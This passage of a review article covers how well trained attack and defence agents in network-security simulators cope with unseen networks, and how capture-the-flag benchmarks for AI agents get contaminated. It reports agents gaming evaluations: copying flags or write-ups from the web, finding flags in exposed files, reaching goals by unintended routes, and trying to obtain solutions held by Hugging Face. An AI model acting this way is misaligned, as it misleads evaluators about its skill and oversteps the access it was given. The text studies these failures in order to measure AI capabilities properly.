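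The targets' location can also give an agent a shortcut. NASim's original generator always put one sensitive host in a special subnet and another at the outer end of a branching group of user subnets. A new seed changed the software and firewall rules but not this arrangement. The current generator can randomise the goal, but NASim's *Scenario Generator* lists this option as off by default.

In NASimEmu's scenarios, every sensitive host runs the MySQL database service, which other hosts may also run. Prioritising hosts with MySQL is therefore useful in both the training and the test scenarios. Janisch and colleagues used this pattern to explain one of their agent's choices in a demonstration on virtual machines.

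The rule is reasonable, since databases often hold valuable information and a human attacker might follow the same rule. But the test scenarios can't show what the agent would do in an organisation that stores such information elsewhere.

A generator can also leave out patterns that real networks have. NASimEmu's dynamic scenarios choose the software on each host independently, whereas real hosts in the same subnet often have similar software. Finding a weakness on one host in these scenarios doesn't help an agent predict weaknesses on its neighbours, so the test can't show whether the agent would use such similarities. NASim's *Scenario Generation Explanation* describes a method for fully random networks that makes software more likely to appear on a host if earlier hosts already have it. NASimJax has an optional setting that gives the hosts in each subnet similar software.

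### What the simulators leave out

Simulators omit most of the detail of real attacks because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. In Schwartz and Kurniawati's tests, NASim loaded a network of ten hosts in 0.0007 seconds, while a single virtual machine took 0.249 seconds, about 350 times as long.

The largest omission from the simulated networks is the software itself. In NASimJax, a vulnerability is a combination of an operating system with a service or process, and each has a matching exploit in the agent's list of actions. Held-out networks contain only the same combinations, arranged differently. In their experiments, Simon and colleagues also blocked the agent from choosing exploits that didn't match a host's operating system and software, so it didn't have to learn which exploit fits which vulnerability.

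Simulators differ in whether exploits can fail by chance. In NASimEmu's simulation, an exploit always works if the right service is present, although on its virtual machines exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. NASim can give each exploit a probability of success, but its generator sets this to 100% by default. C-CyberBattleSim's example settings use success rates from 60% to 100% and allow some services to be down. In the MAL Simulator, Nyberg and colleagues made attack steps more likely to fail the longer they would normally take. If exploits never fail by chance, an agent can reasonably treat one failure as proof that the exploit will not work on that host. Doing the same on a network where exploits sometimes fail by chance would make it give up too early.

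NASimEmu and NASimJax also have no defender to notice the attack, block traffic or repair a host, so a noisy attack carries no risk of discovery. NASimJax does deduct one point for each scan and three for each exploit or escalation, which discourages guessing, but the deduction stays the same no matter how many attempts the agent has already made.

*A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) classifies NASim as "completely static" and CyberBattleSim as "semi-dynamic". "Static" here means that the network does not change during an attack, so a simulator can generate a new network for every episode and still be static. The term has a different meaning in NASimEmu's static scenarios.

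CyberBattleSim includes a simple defender that picks hosts at random and tries to restore them to a clean state. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, replaced it with one that learns and can also block traffic and stop services. This gave the attackers a more realistic opponent, but the researchers trained and tested all their agents on the same ten-host network, so they did not test whether the attackers could cope with a new one.

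In these simulators, a general exploit policy therefore amounts to skill in ordering known actions. The agent must decide which host to scan, when it has enough information to try an exploit, whether to seek full control of a host and where to go next. Simon and colleagues intend NASimJax for studying such decisions across different networks, and exclude questions about how exploits work or how defenders respond.

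## How trained attack agents fared on networks they had not seen

Researchers have tested trained attack agents on networks with new addresses, new layouts, extra connections and differently configured machines. Some agents failed after a change that a human attacker would barely notice, and a few coped with much larger changes. Memorisation doesn't explain every failure, because some of the agents that failed had learned little that worked even on their training networks.

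### One network, six sets of addresses

In their March 2026 study of the NetSecGame simulator, Lukáš and colleagues made the smallest change between training and test networks. They list eleven papers on automated attackers and defenders, eight of which tested agents on unseen networks. Such tests often change several things at once, such as the size of the network and the position of the target, so a failure could have several causes. Lukáš and colleagues therefore used six versions of one company network that differed only in their addresses, five for training and the sixth for testing.

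The network has five office computers and five servers, with a firewall that limits traffic between the two groups. The agent starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to find certain data on the servers and send it out of the network.

Besides DDQN and the hybrid LLM-BERT, the study included two DQN agents, which scored each action using twelve numbers and differed in how they stored past experience. A "conceptual" agent used fixed rules to replace each address with a description, such as "a machine that runs a certain service", and learned from the descriptions. MAML and Reptile were meta-learning agents, and ReAct was a language model with written instructions. The table shows the percentage of episodes each agent won, and the gap between the two scores where both exist.

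| Agent | Training versions | Unseen version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| DQN, first agent | 37.2 | 2.1 | 35.1 |
| DQN, second agent | 34.6 | 2.5 | 32.1 |
| Conceptual agent | about 95 | 65.5 | about 30 |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2 | 51.6 | 0.6 |
| MAML | 35–42 | 40.0 | about 0 |
| Reptile | – | 2.8 | – |
| ReAct | not trained | 95.1 | – |
| Random choice | not trained | 6.0 | – |

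Several of these gaps are approximate because the training scores don't all measure the same thing. The DQN scores were recorded during training, when the agents still took some actions at random. The conceptual agent's 95% is the level at which four of its five training runs stopped, and the fifth run never reached it. A score taken when an agent crosses a threshold tends to overstate its skill. Lukáš and colleagues also give two scores on unseen networks for the second DQN agent, 2.47% and 3.07%. Using the higher one would reduce its gap to 31.5 points.

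A plausible cause of DDQN's failure is its text encoder, which turns each description of the game into a list of numbers. When the researchers encoded situations from the same network under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters. A familiar situation with new addresses was therefore encoded as if it were unfamiliar. On the sixth version, DDQN spent nearly the whole episode on the scanning and searching that normally come first.

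The size of DDQN's gap is in some doubt, however. Lukáš and colleagues report that DDQN won every episode on all five training versions, but in a later analysis of its behaviour they put its solve rate on a training version at zero. The two figures can't both be right for the same frozen policy. If the later one were correct, DDQN would have had no gap.

### What the addresses don't explain

Memorised addresses can't fully explain why the agents failed, because the DQN agents never received any addresses. Their input was twelve numbers describing such things as how many services a machine runs, whether the agent already controls it and how well connected it is. New addresses should leave all of these numbers unchanged, yet both DQN agents did worse than random choice on the sixth version.

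Some of the drop appears even when the network stays the same. Other DQN agents trained on a single version of the network and were tested on that version, with no new addresses. The first type won 47.6% of episodes during training but 25.2% once frozen, and the second type went from 51.5% to 35.4%. This may be because a frozen agent always takes the action it scores highest, so it can repeat a useless action until time runs out. During training, occasional random actions would free it. Keshari's Procgen agents showed a similar weakness in the game Miner.

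Lukáš and colleagues compare the frozen agents' scores and report an average drop of 28 points:

((25.20 − 2.07) + (35.40 − 2.47)) / 2 = 28.03.

This comparison is fairer, since all four scores come from frozen policies. But it compares agents trained on one version with agents trained on five, so the change of network is not the only difference. A direct test would freeze the agents trained on five versions and run them on one of those five. The study's behavioural analysis includes such a test for the first DQN agent. According to the analysis, the agent solved that version less often than random choice did, and about as often as it solved the unseen version. This suggests that the agent had learned very little even on the networks it trained on.

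The meta-learning agent MAML used the same twelve numbers and won 40% of episodes on the sixth version, so the numbers contain enough information for a moderately good policy. MAML had also trained for 100,000 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the DQN agents, and had practised for 150 episodes on the new version. Address-free inputs and practice on the target were not enough without an effective training method. Reptile, also a meta-learning agent, had the same inputs, type of neural network, number of training episodes and kind of practice as MAML, but won only 2.8%. Its results had swung widely during training without lasting improvement.

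Memorisation doesn't easily explain the conceptual agent's result either. Its rules removed the addresses before it learned anything, yet its score still appears to have fallen by about 30 points. When several machines fit one description, the agent typically picks one at random. This limits how well it can do, but it happened during training too, so it doesn't obviously explain the fall. The study therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that dependence on addresses probably ruined DDQN's performance, but that an agent that ignores addresses can still fail on a new version.

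### The language model's score

ReAct won 250 of its 263 episodes on the sixth version, taking about 28 steps when it won. The conceptual agent, the best of those trained in the simulator, took about 50. In 12 of ReAct's 13 losses, the language model used up its allowance of invalid actions, so these losses may have come more from trouble producing valid commands than from poor attack planning.

ReAct never trained on the five earlier versions, so it has no generalisation gap to measure. Its score is evidence that a language model can play this game well without practice, but not that training on some networks produced a skill that carried over to others.

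The result also comes from a single unseen version. ReAct's solve rate varied substantially among the other five, which differed only in their addresses, so a test version with different addresses might have given a noticeably different figure. Lukáš and colleagues recommend testing on more unseen versions and reporting how much the scores vary.

They also warn against treating the table as a ranking of learning methods, because the agents had different kinds of help. DDQN received a complete list of the game's actions in advance. MAML and Reptile could practise on the test network. The conceptual agent had hand-written rules that excluded pointless actions, and it trained for 331,000 episodes. ReAct relied on a large language model at every step. The scores measure each agent as a whole, so they don't show how much each advantage contributed.

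### Designs that ignore the order of machines

Janisch and colleagues had already found in 2023 that an agent's design could affect how well it coped with new networks. They compared two neural networks in NASimEmu. The first, a common type with room for 30 machines, treated each position in its input separately, so what it learned about a machine in the third position did not apply to an identical machine in the eighth. The second applied the same calculation to every machine, so it could take in a computer network of any size. It had 4,684 adjustable values, compared with 77,294 in the first.

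The fixed and flexible designs did about equally well on the training scenarios. On new scenarios, with different layouts and sizes, the flexible design did better on average over six runs. Janisch and colleagues first trained on small networks and tested on larger ones. They then did the reverse to make the comparison fair, because training on small networks had left many of the fixed design's 30 places empty.

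The experiment shows that two agents with similar training scores can perform differently on new networks, but it does not show that the better one was good at attacking them. Returns on NASimEmu's training and test scenarios are not comparable, so the results do not measure a generalisation gap. Neither agent could remember earlier actions or see how the subnets were connected, and Janisch and colleagues did not expect either to play the scenarios perfectly.

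Research on defensive agents gives firmer numbers for the same weakness. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, trained agents to protect a simulated company network from an intruder. A perfect defence scores zero and anything worse is negative. Their best agent, a large group of models that voted on each action, scored −57.1 and came second in a public competition. They then altered the network without retraining the agents:

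- When they swapped the names and system software of two servers, the score fell to −172.3, about three times the original loss.
- A similar swap among four users' machines, which also changed the order in which the attacker found new machines, gave −166.2.
- Extra routes for the attacker did much less harm and gave −71.2.

The agents' input had a fixed place for each machine, so after a swap they applied what they had learned about one machine to another. The swap among users' machines also changed the agents' ranking. A single model that had scored −73.4 on the original network, well behind the voting group, scored −95.2 after this swap, the best score of the six agents. Wolk and colleagues think that swaps like these are less likely in practice than extra attack routes, since defenders usually know some facts about each of their machines.

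They also introduced a less efficient attacker, which wasted turns on machines it already controlled. Three simple, untrained defenders did better against it than against the original attacker, but five of the six trained defenders did worse, including the voting group, whose losses rose by 38%. So testing against an unfamiliar opponent can reveal that a policy is narrow, even when the opponent is weaker.

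King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much the order of machines in the same simulated network affected three defence models. One model had a fixed place for each machine, and the other two were designed to ignore the order. On the original network, the fixed-order model scored −57.3, slightly better than the other two at −62.1 and −60.1. When all the machines were shuffled, the fixed-order model's score dropped to about −1,951, close to the −1,999 of a defender that acts at random, while the other two models' scores changed by less than 2%.

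In a simpler simulator, those two designs also let the researchers do without a large training set. King and colleagues trained one of them on a single random network of 40 machines and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. It scored 0.996 on average, where 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine. The same design scored only 0.56 when trained and tested on networks of 20 machines, so the method was unreliable. Both designs also struggled in the competition network when the researchers added eight more user machines. Ignoring the order of machines removes one source of failure, but a larger network can still be harder to defend.

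### Training on sparse and dense networks

The choice of training networks can matter as much as the agent's design. Simon and colleagues examined this in NASimJax by training each policy at one topology density and testing it at five. They used networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts and repeated each training run with five seeds.

Simon and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training networks. The simplest, domain randomisation, draws a new network from the generator for every episode. Two others were versions of prioritised level replay, which more often reuses networks from which the agent has more left to learn. The fourth, ACCEL, also makes small edits to such networks. They ran all four with an ordinary policy and with a recurrent one, which has a built-in memory.

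At 16 hosts, neither the method nor the training density made a meaningful difference. At 26 hosts, the methods differed greatly for policies trained at the highest density. Plain randomisation had an average solve rate of about 29% across the five test densities, or about 19% with a recurrent policy. All three replay methods stayed above 90% with a recurrent policy.

Simon and colleagues think this collapse comes from the order in which an agent meets easy and hard tasks. Dense networks are usually harder, so an agent that trains on them has few easy cases to build its skill on. The replay methods partly make up for this by concentrating on networks that suit the agent's current level. Memorising particular networks is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because plain randomisation gives the agent a new network in every episode.

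An in-distribution test from the same study fits this explanation. Policies trained with plain randomisation on 40-host networks of medium density solved only about 15% of new networks from the same generator settings. A different learning algorithm raised this to about 37%, but Simon and colleagues still did not consider the resulting policy meaningful. Density had not changed between training and testing, so it could not explain the low scores. Researchers who saw only the test results might have mistaken a failure to learn for a failure to generalise.

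In the most surprising result, policies trained at the lowest density did best at every test density on networks of 26 and 40 hosts, including densities well above their own. Differences in test difficulty can't explain this, because all policies for a given network size faced the same test networks. Simon and colleagues recommend training on sparse networks when the eventual targets are dense, although matching the training distribution to the test is usually the safe choice.

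Replay did not always make training succeed on dense networks. With 40 hosts, the highest training density and a recurrent policy, the two versions of prioritised level replay averaged about 72% and 55%, while ACCEL averaged about 31%. ACCEL gradually makes manageable networks harder, so it helps little if the generator rarely produces a manageable one to start from.

Unequal tuning could have distorted these comparisons, as it can in Procgen. For ordinary policies, the researchers tried 331 combinations of settings for plain randomisation, 275 for ACCEL and more than 470 for each version of prioritised level replay. Plain randomisation suffered most from dense training despite having more tuning than ACCEL, so a lack of tuning probably wasn't the main cause of its poor result. The comparison is weaker for recurrent policies because plain randomisation had only 38 trials, while ACCEL had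 258.

Simon and colleagues limit their claims about generalisation to changes in topology density. They also note that the solve rate doesn't distinguish a quick, quiet attack from a slow, noisy one. They leave open whether the policies would work in an emulator, on a real company's network or against a defender.

### The same flaw on an altered machine

Whereas NASimJax varies how machines are connected, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the machines themselves in *Mind the Gap*. Each of their 20 test environments had one machine running real software with a known vulnerability. They made three copies of each machine that kept the vulnerability but changed other details, such as the operating system version or the other visible services. They trained an agent on the original machine, then tested it on the copies without further learning.

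| Method | Average success rate on altered copies | Gap in average return |
|---|---|---|
| April | 0.14 | 990 |
| PPO | 0.44 | 624 |
| Combined method, 3 synthetic machines | 0.83 | 172 |
| Combined method, 5 synthetic machines | 0.92 | 52 |
| Combined method, 8 synthetic machines | 0.91 | 61 |

PPO is a standard algorithm and was the baseline in the Procgen competition. April is an earlier penetration-testing system from some of the same researchers. Both did well on the original machines. A successful break-in earned 1,000 points, so April's gap of 990 was nearly the full reward. The more elaborate agent generalised less well, as was also the case with Wolk and colleagues' voting group.

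The combined method added domain randomisation and meta-learning. A language model produced varied descriptions of each training machine, human experts checked that they were plausible, and the agent learned how to adapt by training on these synthetic machines. Five synthetic machines per original worked about as well as eight. The comparison doesn't include either technique alone, so it can't show which contributed more.

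These results are good, but the novelty was limited, because the agent already knew the vulnerability and had to recognise it in different surroundings. Zhou and colleagues also moved agents to a machine with a different vulnerability, but let them continue training there. The combined method gave an average starting return of 589, compared with 130 for an agent trained with PPO alone and 47 for one that started from scratch. It also cut average training time from 4,045 seconds to 2,429. The earlier training helped, but this part of the study measured how quickly agents learned a new target, so it provides little evidence about whether they could attack it straight away.

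Zhou and colleagues describe their test machines as somewhat idealised. Most of the vulnerabilities were of one general type, and there were no decoy systems to mislead attackers.

### From the simulator to running software

A policy that handles new simulated networks may still fail on real software, where commands take time and sometimes don't work. Few researchers have tested this. Nyberg and colleagues based their simulated network on an emulated one but tested their agents only in the simulator, noting that a proper evaluation in the emulator would be a major project with little precedent.

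*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes defensive agents that trained in a simulator before facing attacks on a cyber range, an isolated network of machines for security exercises. The researchers had built only one such network, and they trained the agents in simulation partly so that they could hold that network out to test whether the agents generalised.

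Janisch and colleagues reported a single demonstration of an attack agent in 2023. They trained the flexible version of their agent in NASimEmu's simulator, then ran it on a network of ten virtual machines, including the attacker's machine and a router. The agent recovered the target data in 17 steps. When a connection or an exploit failed, the agent's view of the network stayed the same, so it usually tried the same action again.

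That habit worked well here, though it could trap an agent when an action has no chance of succeeding. The demonstration is also weak evidence of generalisation to new layouts. According to the main text, the virtual network was a new instance of a scenario the agent had trained on, but the appendix names a scenario it had not trained on. If the main text is right, the agent already knew the general layout. Indeed, Janisch and colleagues attribute one of its choices to its experience of which subnet was likely to hold valuable data.

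*Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports a larger test, in which the agent did much better than DDQN. The agent trained on one simulated network and then attacked four altered versions of it in an emulator. The first had scrambled addresses, and the second had new host names and identifiers and a different order of discovery. In the third, the researchers added and removed machines that the attack didn't depend on, and in the fourth they moved the important machines to other subnets. The agent succeeded in all 40 runs, ten on each version, and took the best possible route every time.

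A trained agent can therefore succeed after a network's addresses change. But the important machines kept their vulnerabilities in all four versions, and the best plan of attack stayed the same. An agent could have passed by remembering that plan, as long as it could find the right machines under their new names and addresses. The test shows that the agent didn't depend on the details that changed, but not whether it could have worked out a different plan for a network that needed one.

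*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) moved attack policies from two other simulators to NASim without retraining them. Software translated the agent's observations into the form its policy expected. This was enough when the original simulator and NASim described networks in similar ways. When they didn't, the transfer failed completely unless the policy also had a learned component to bridge the difference.

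The study also measured how closely the transferred policies' mixes of scans, exploits and other actions matched that of a policy from a NASim emulator, with zero meaning an identical mix. The transferred policies scored 0.087 and 0.085, while an untranslated policy that never won scored 0.111. The transferred policies matched more closely, but the gap is small given that only they could win, so a realistic mix of actions is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. Running the transferred policies directly in an emulator remains an unsolved problem.

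## How fixed capture-the-flag benchmarks let remembered answers in

Fixed capture-the-flag benchmarks test every language model agent on the same challenges, most of which come from past competitions. Evaluators seldom know which challenges a model's training data covers, so they can't divide a benchmark into training and held-out challenges or calculate a generalisation gap.

### Three collections of old challenges

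| Benchmark | Challenges | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a competition aimed mainly at students |
| NYU CTF Bench | 210 | Competitions held between 2017 and 2023 |
| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions at professional level |

In InterCode-CTF, the agent works through a text command line. Milner and colleagues report that GPT-4 originally solved 40 of the 100 tasks but struggled with those that needed several steps of investigation. Lee, Bae and Yun explain in *CTFusion* (2026) that Cybench's developers chose recent challenges of widely varying difficulty. Cybench came out in 2024, so even its newest challenges are now more than two years old.

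In all three, an attempt succeeds if the agent submits the correct flag. Cybench's developers also split challenges into subtasks, which allows partial credit. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published partial-credit scores (the fraction of subtasks solved) for eight older models on all 40 challenges.

Percentages from different evaluators are often not comparable, because the evaluators allow different budgets and numbers of attempts. Lee and colleagues gave each agent up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Anthropic had one of its Claude models attempt each Cybench challenge ten times and reported the share of attempts that succeeded.

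Faulty challenges and grading can also distort the scores. Lee and colleagues found problems such as missing files in 26 of the NYU CTF Bench challenges and used only 180 of the 210 in their tests. Anthropic found that its earlier Cybench grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, which makes them hard to tell apart. Capture-the-flag scores have risen quickly, with OpenAI's success rate going from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

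Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined Cybench with several other tests. Most of the collection's more than 10,000 items are multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both Cybench, where it solved 46% of the challenges, and a set of 23 basic challenges, where it solved 75%. The researchers considered the basic set nearly saturated. They work for a company that entered its own models in competition with Claude.

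CAIBench also reports that GPT-5 answered 87% of the questions in one multiple-choice security test correctly but solved only 28% of the Cybench challenges. A model could therefore have read widely about security during training without being able to solve these challenges, from memory or otherwise.

By April 2026 the best Cybench scores had reached the maximum. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 Cybench challenges, and the model succeeded in all ten attempts at each. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most advanced models.

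Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, also had a perfect Cybench score, so Cybench could not distinguish it from Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that require a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, leaves out Cybench and drops CyberGym because it is saturated.

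In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% both on single challenges in attacking networks and on those in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its predecessor had scored 94% and 85%. Both models scored about half on a third group, which tested evasion, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a broader warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

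But strong models do not get top scores in every set-up. When Milner and colleagues tested six of them on Cybench in 2026, the median model recovered a flag in only 36% of its runs, compared with 79% on InterCode-CTF. Their $3 limit on each attempt may have held the models back, and so may faulty connections, since in at least one Cybench run the agent could not reach its target. A low score in one study therefore does not prove that the benchmark is still hard.

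A perfect score doesn't show whether, or how much, a model relied on remembered answers, because a model that can solve every challenge unaided will score 100% whether or not it has also seen them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. If both models are near the ceiling, equal scores are weak evidence of equal skill.

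### How an answer can reach the agent

An agent may get the answer to an old challenge from its model's training data, from the web during the test, or from files in the test environment. A success counts the same in the final score whichever route the agent used, but each route needs different precautions.

One of Milner and colleagues' InterCode-CTF runs illustrates how a remembered answer can come from training data. An agent based on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro worked out that it needed to run a particular program to get the flag. It could not download the program and found nothing useful in the local files. The agent then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag without ever running the program.

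Models could plausibly have memorised answers to challenges in any of the three benchmarks. Lee and colleagues note that the challenges in NYU CTF Bench date from 2023 or earlier, while the developers of the three models they tested give training-data cutoffs between April 2024 and early 2025. Many of the challenges had public solutions before those cutoffs, so the solutions could have been in the training data, though the dates alone don't show that they were.

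Lee and colleagues tested the web route by adding a search tool to D-CIPHER, an agent system in which one language model plans and others carry out the tasks. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 attempts to cheat by relying on an existing solution. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published write-up. One agent discovered that a public software package for the benchmark contained all the flags.

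The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves if both versions of the system ran with the same three models on the same 180 challenges:

0.1259 × 540 ≈ 68; 0.2407 × 540 ≈ 130.

The search tool therefore added about 62 solves. The 71 attempts to cheat could account for all of them, but some attempts may have failed, and others may have been on challenges the agent would have solved anyway.

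Human competitors routinely look up techniques and similar vulnerabilities, so banning web searches may make an agent do worse than it would in practice. Lee and colleagues describe one challenge in which the agent read general guides and then did the work itself. The version without a search tool solved the same challenge, so the agent that searched did not necessarily lack the skill.

CAISI, the US government centre for which Hamin and Edelman wrote, looked for cheating in its own past evaluations. It used a language model to search the records, and people checked every successful case. On Cybench, GPT-5 used online solutions to succeed in three instances, and o3 did so in one. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked, which were mostly older or less capable. It warns that its tool may have missed some cases. The number of attempts also varied between models, so the counts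 do not reliably measure how often each one cheats.

The danger extends beyond agents that read public web pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a test called ExploitGym had tried to obtain solutions held by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Finally, agents can find answers in files in the test environment. CAISI realised that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file its staff had not meant to make available.

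CAISI calls both web lookups and leaks from the environment "solution contamination", and distinguishes them from contamination of the training data. A model cannot have memorised a challenge created after the model's training, but it may still find a solution online or the flag in a file.

### What a correct flag leaves out

Scoring programs check only the flag, so an agent could succeed by guessing it. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess Cybench flags from words and clues in the challenge, but never succeeded.

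An agent can also break into a system without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In the CVE-Bench benchmark, agents must exploit a specific known vulnerability and prove it by causing a certain effect on a server. CAISI found that models caused the effect some other way in several tasks in its own version of the benchmark. Those models had not remembered the solution, but their scores were still a misleading measure of how well they could exploit the vulnerability.

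Milner and colleagues used full records of the attempts to work out how agents had obtained their flags:

1. They arranged each agent's actions and the system's responses in order of time.
2. They labelled each action by the stage of a penetration test to which it belonged, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness.
3. They located the first appearance of the flag and checked whether the agent had genuinely exploited the target before then.
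4. Two language models judged every record separately. People reviewed the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

The table combines the study's counts and percentages for the 1,056 recovered flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it directly exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
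| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The 115 flags that agents worked out are the hardest to classify, because careful reasoning may be the skill that a challenge tests, as in a cryptography puzzle. Milner and colleagues therefore keep these flags separate from the remaining 171, which they call unsupported.

Exposed flags, which reflect weaknesses in the challenges or their set-up, account for most of the unsupported group. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small benchmark, to 31.0% on Cybench. Cybench also had the lowest recovery rate of the four benchmarks, so a low score did not mean more trustworthy successes.

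When the researchers counted only flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. Although the drops were similar, the models' ranking changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change. It was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06, or practically no relationship, on challenges from the training site Hack The Box. The median model recovered 87% of the flags there, so the models may have been too close together for either ranking to mean much.

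Removing the worst challenges would solve only part of the problem. All six models found an exposed flag in just five challenges. In 40.3% of the 196 challenges where at least one model recovered the flag, some of the recovered flags were backed by attacks and others were not. The same challenge could therefore be a valid test for one agent and not for another.

The researchers tried to identify suspicious successes automatically, using keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. This did not help, as the detector flagged 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries and 28.2% of those backed by an attack. Searching a program's text for a flag may be a shortcut in one challenge and a proper part of the analysis in another.

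The full method is more reliable but not perfect. Security researchers independently reviewed 92 records and agreed with 93.5% of the method's verdicts that an agent had carried out a real attack, and with 86.7% of its verdicts that a flag had appeared without a real attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very simple challenges even a person may be unable to tell an exploit from a shortcut.

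Newer benchmarks build some of these checks into the score. ExploitGym, which has 869 known vulnerabilities in real software, uses two safeguards against misleading successes, according to Anthropic's September system card. The flag is a newly generated secret, so a memorised flag is useless. A language model then checks whether the agent exploited the intended vulnerability, which should catch the kind of substitution that CAISI found in CVE-Bench.

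Both safeguards have limits. In Anthropic's evaluation, the same model took the test and judged each success, so the judge could share the agent's mistakes. Even with a new flag, a model may remember a working exploit published before its training ended and use it to obtain the flag.

### Partial credit

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) instead measured progress towards the flag from the records of attempts. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each running on a virtual machine that the agent attacks from a second machine. In early trials, no agent fully solved any challenge, so scoring by the final flag alone would have given them all zero.

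The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining initial access to the machine. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it completes. They ran each of ten models three times on each challenge, with a limit of 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing 35% of checkpoints on average. The next best model completed 22%, and the worst 5%.

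This is more informative than a row of zeros, but it depends on how well someone can judge the records. Two people who scored the same attempts mostly agreed. The best automated method also agreed fairly well with them, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It used one language model to summarise each record and another to judge the summary. When the researchers used a different model for the summaries, agreement fell below chance whichever model acted as judge.

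Al-Kaswan and colleagues let DeepRed's agents search the web but filtered out direct references to the flags and known write-ups. They saw no leaks in the records they checked by hand. The filter could not remove what a model had already learned in training, and they say they cannot rule out such contamination. They chose challenges with public write-ups because they needed the write-ups to define the checkpoints for partial credit. A model that remembered the beginning of a write-up could therefore earn some credit without recalling the flag.

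The agents did best on common types of attack and worst on challenges that required unusual discoveries. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute this to weak planning and difficulty adapting. Common types of attack probably also appear most often in training data, so the result could reflect general skill at standard attacks, memory of similar challenges, or both.

The best score of 35% is a poor guide to the limits of current agents, because the researchers excluded expensive models and much stronger models have appeared since. It also can't be compared with the 100% on Cybench, because it counts checkpoints while the Cybench score counts complete solutions.

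### How much of a score comes from memory

Lee and colleagues made the widest comparison of old and new challenges. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on NYU CTF Bench and in five live competitions whose challenges had not been public before. Each model ran in two agent systems, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old benchmark and 6.3% in the competitions. All three models succeeded more than twice as often on the old challenges, but they ranked in the same order on both sets.

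If the old and new challenges had been equally difficult, contamination might explain more than half of the benchmark score:

(14.4 − 6.3) / 14.4 = 56%.

That condition is hard to check. Lee and colleagues compared ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and found the two sets broadly similar. But CTFtime rates whole competitions, so its ratings are only a rough guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. The researchers call their evidence suggestive and say they cannot separate contamination from difficulty. Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites known challenges while keeping their solutions, reduces this problem by making the old and new versions more alike.

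Lee and colleagues also tested D-CIPHER on unchanged challenges, instructing it not to use any prior knowledge of them and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. They believe much of this drop reflects contamination.

The experiment is limited evidence because telling models not to use remembered answers doesn't erase those answers. The models may have kept using them, which would make the drop understate contamination. They may also have interpreted the instruction too broadly and avoided ordinary security knowledge, which would make the drop too large. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, since it was only 14 solves.

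The records of individual attempts suggest a much smaller effect, but they measure only how often models remembered the flag itself. Human reviewers in Milner and colleagues' study judged that models had recalled nine of the 1,056 recovered flags, or 0.9%. The other eight flags in the table's row for remembered or looked-up answers came from outside sources. If a model remembered the method from a write-up and then carried out the attack, the study would still count the flag as backed by an attack. The 0.9% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of contamination's total effect.

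CAISI's four cases of cheating on Cybench involved web searches. It did not measure what the models had memorised in training, so its findings can't fill this gap. It says successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, while unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

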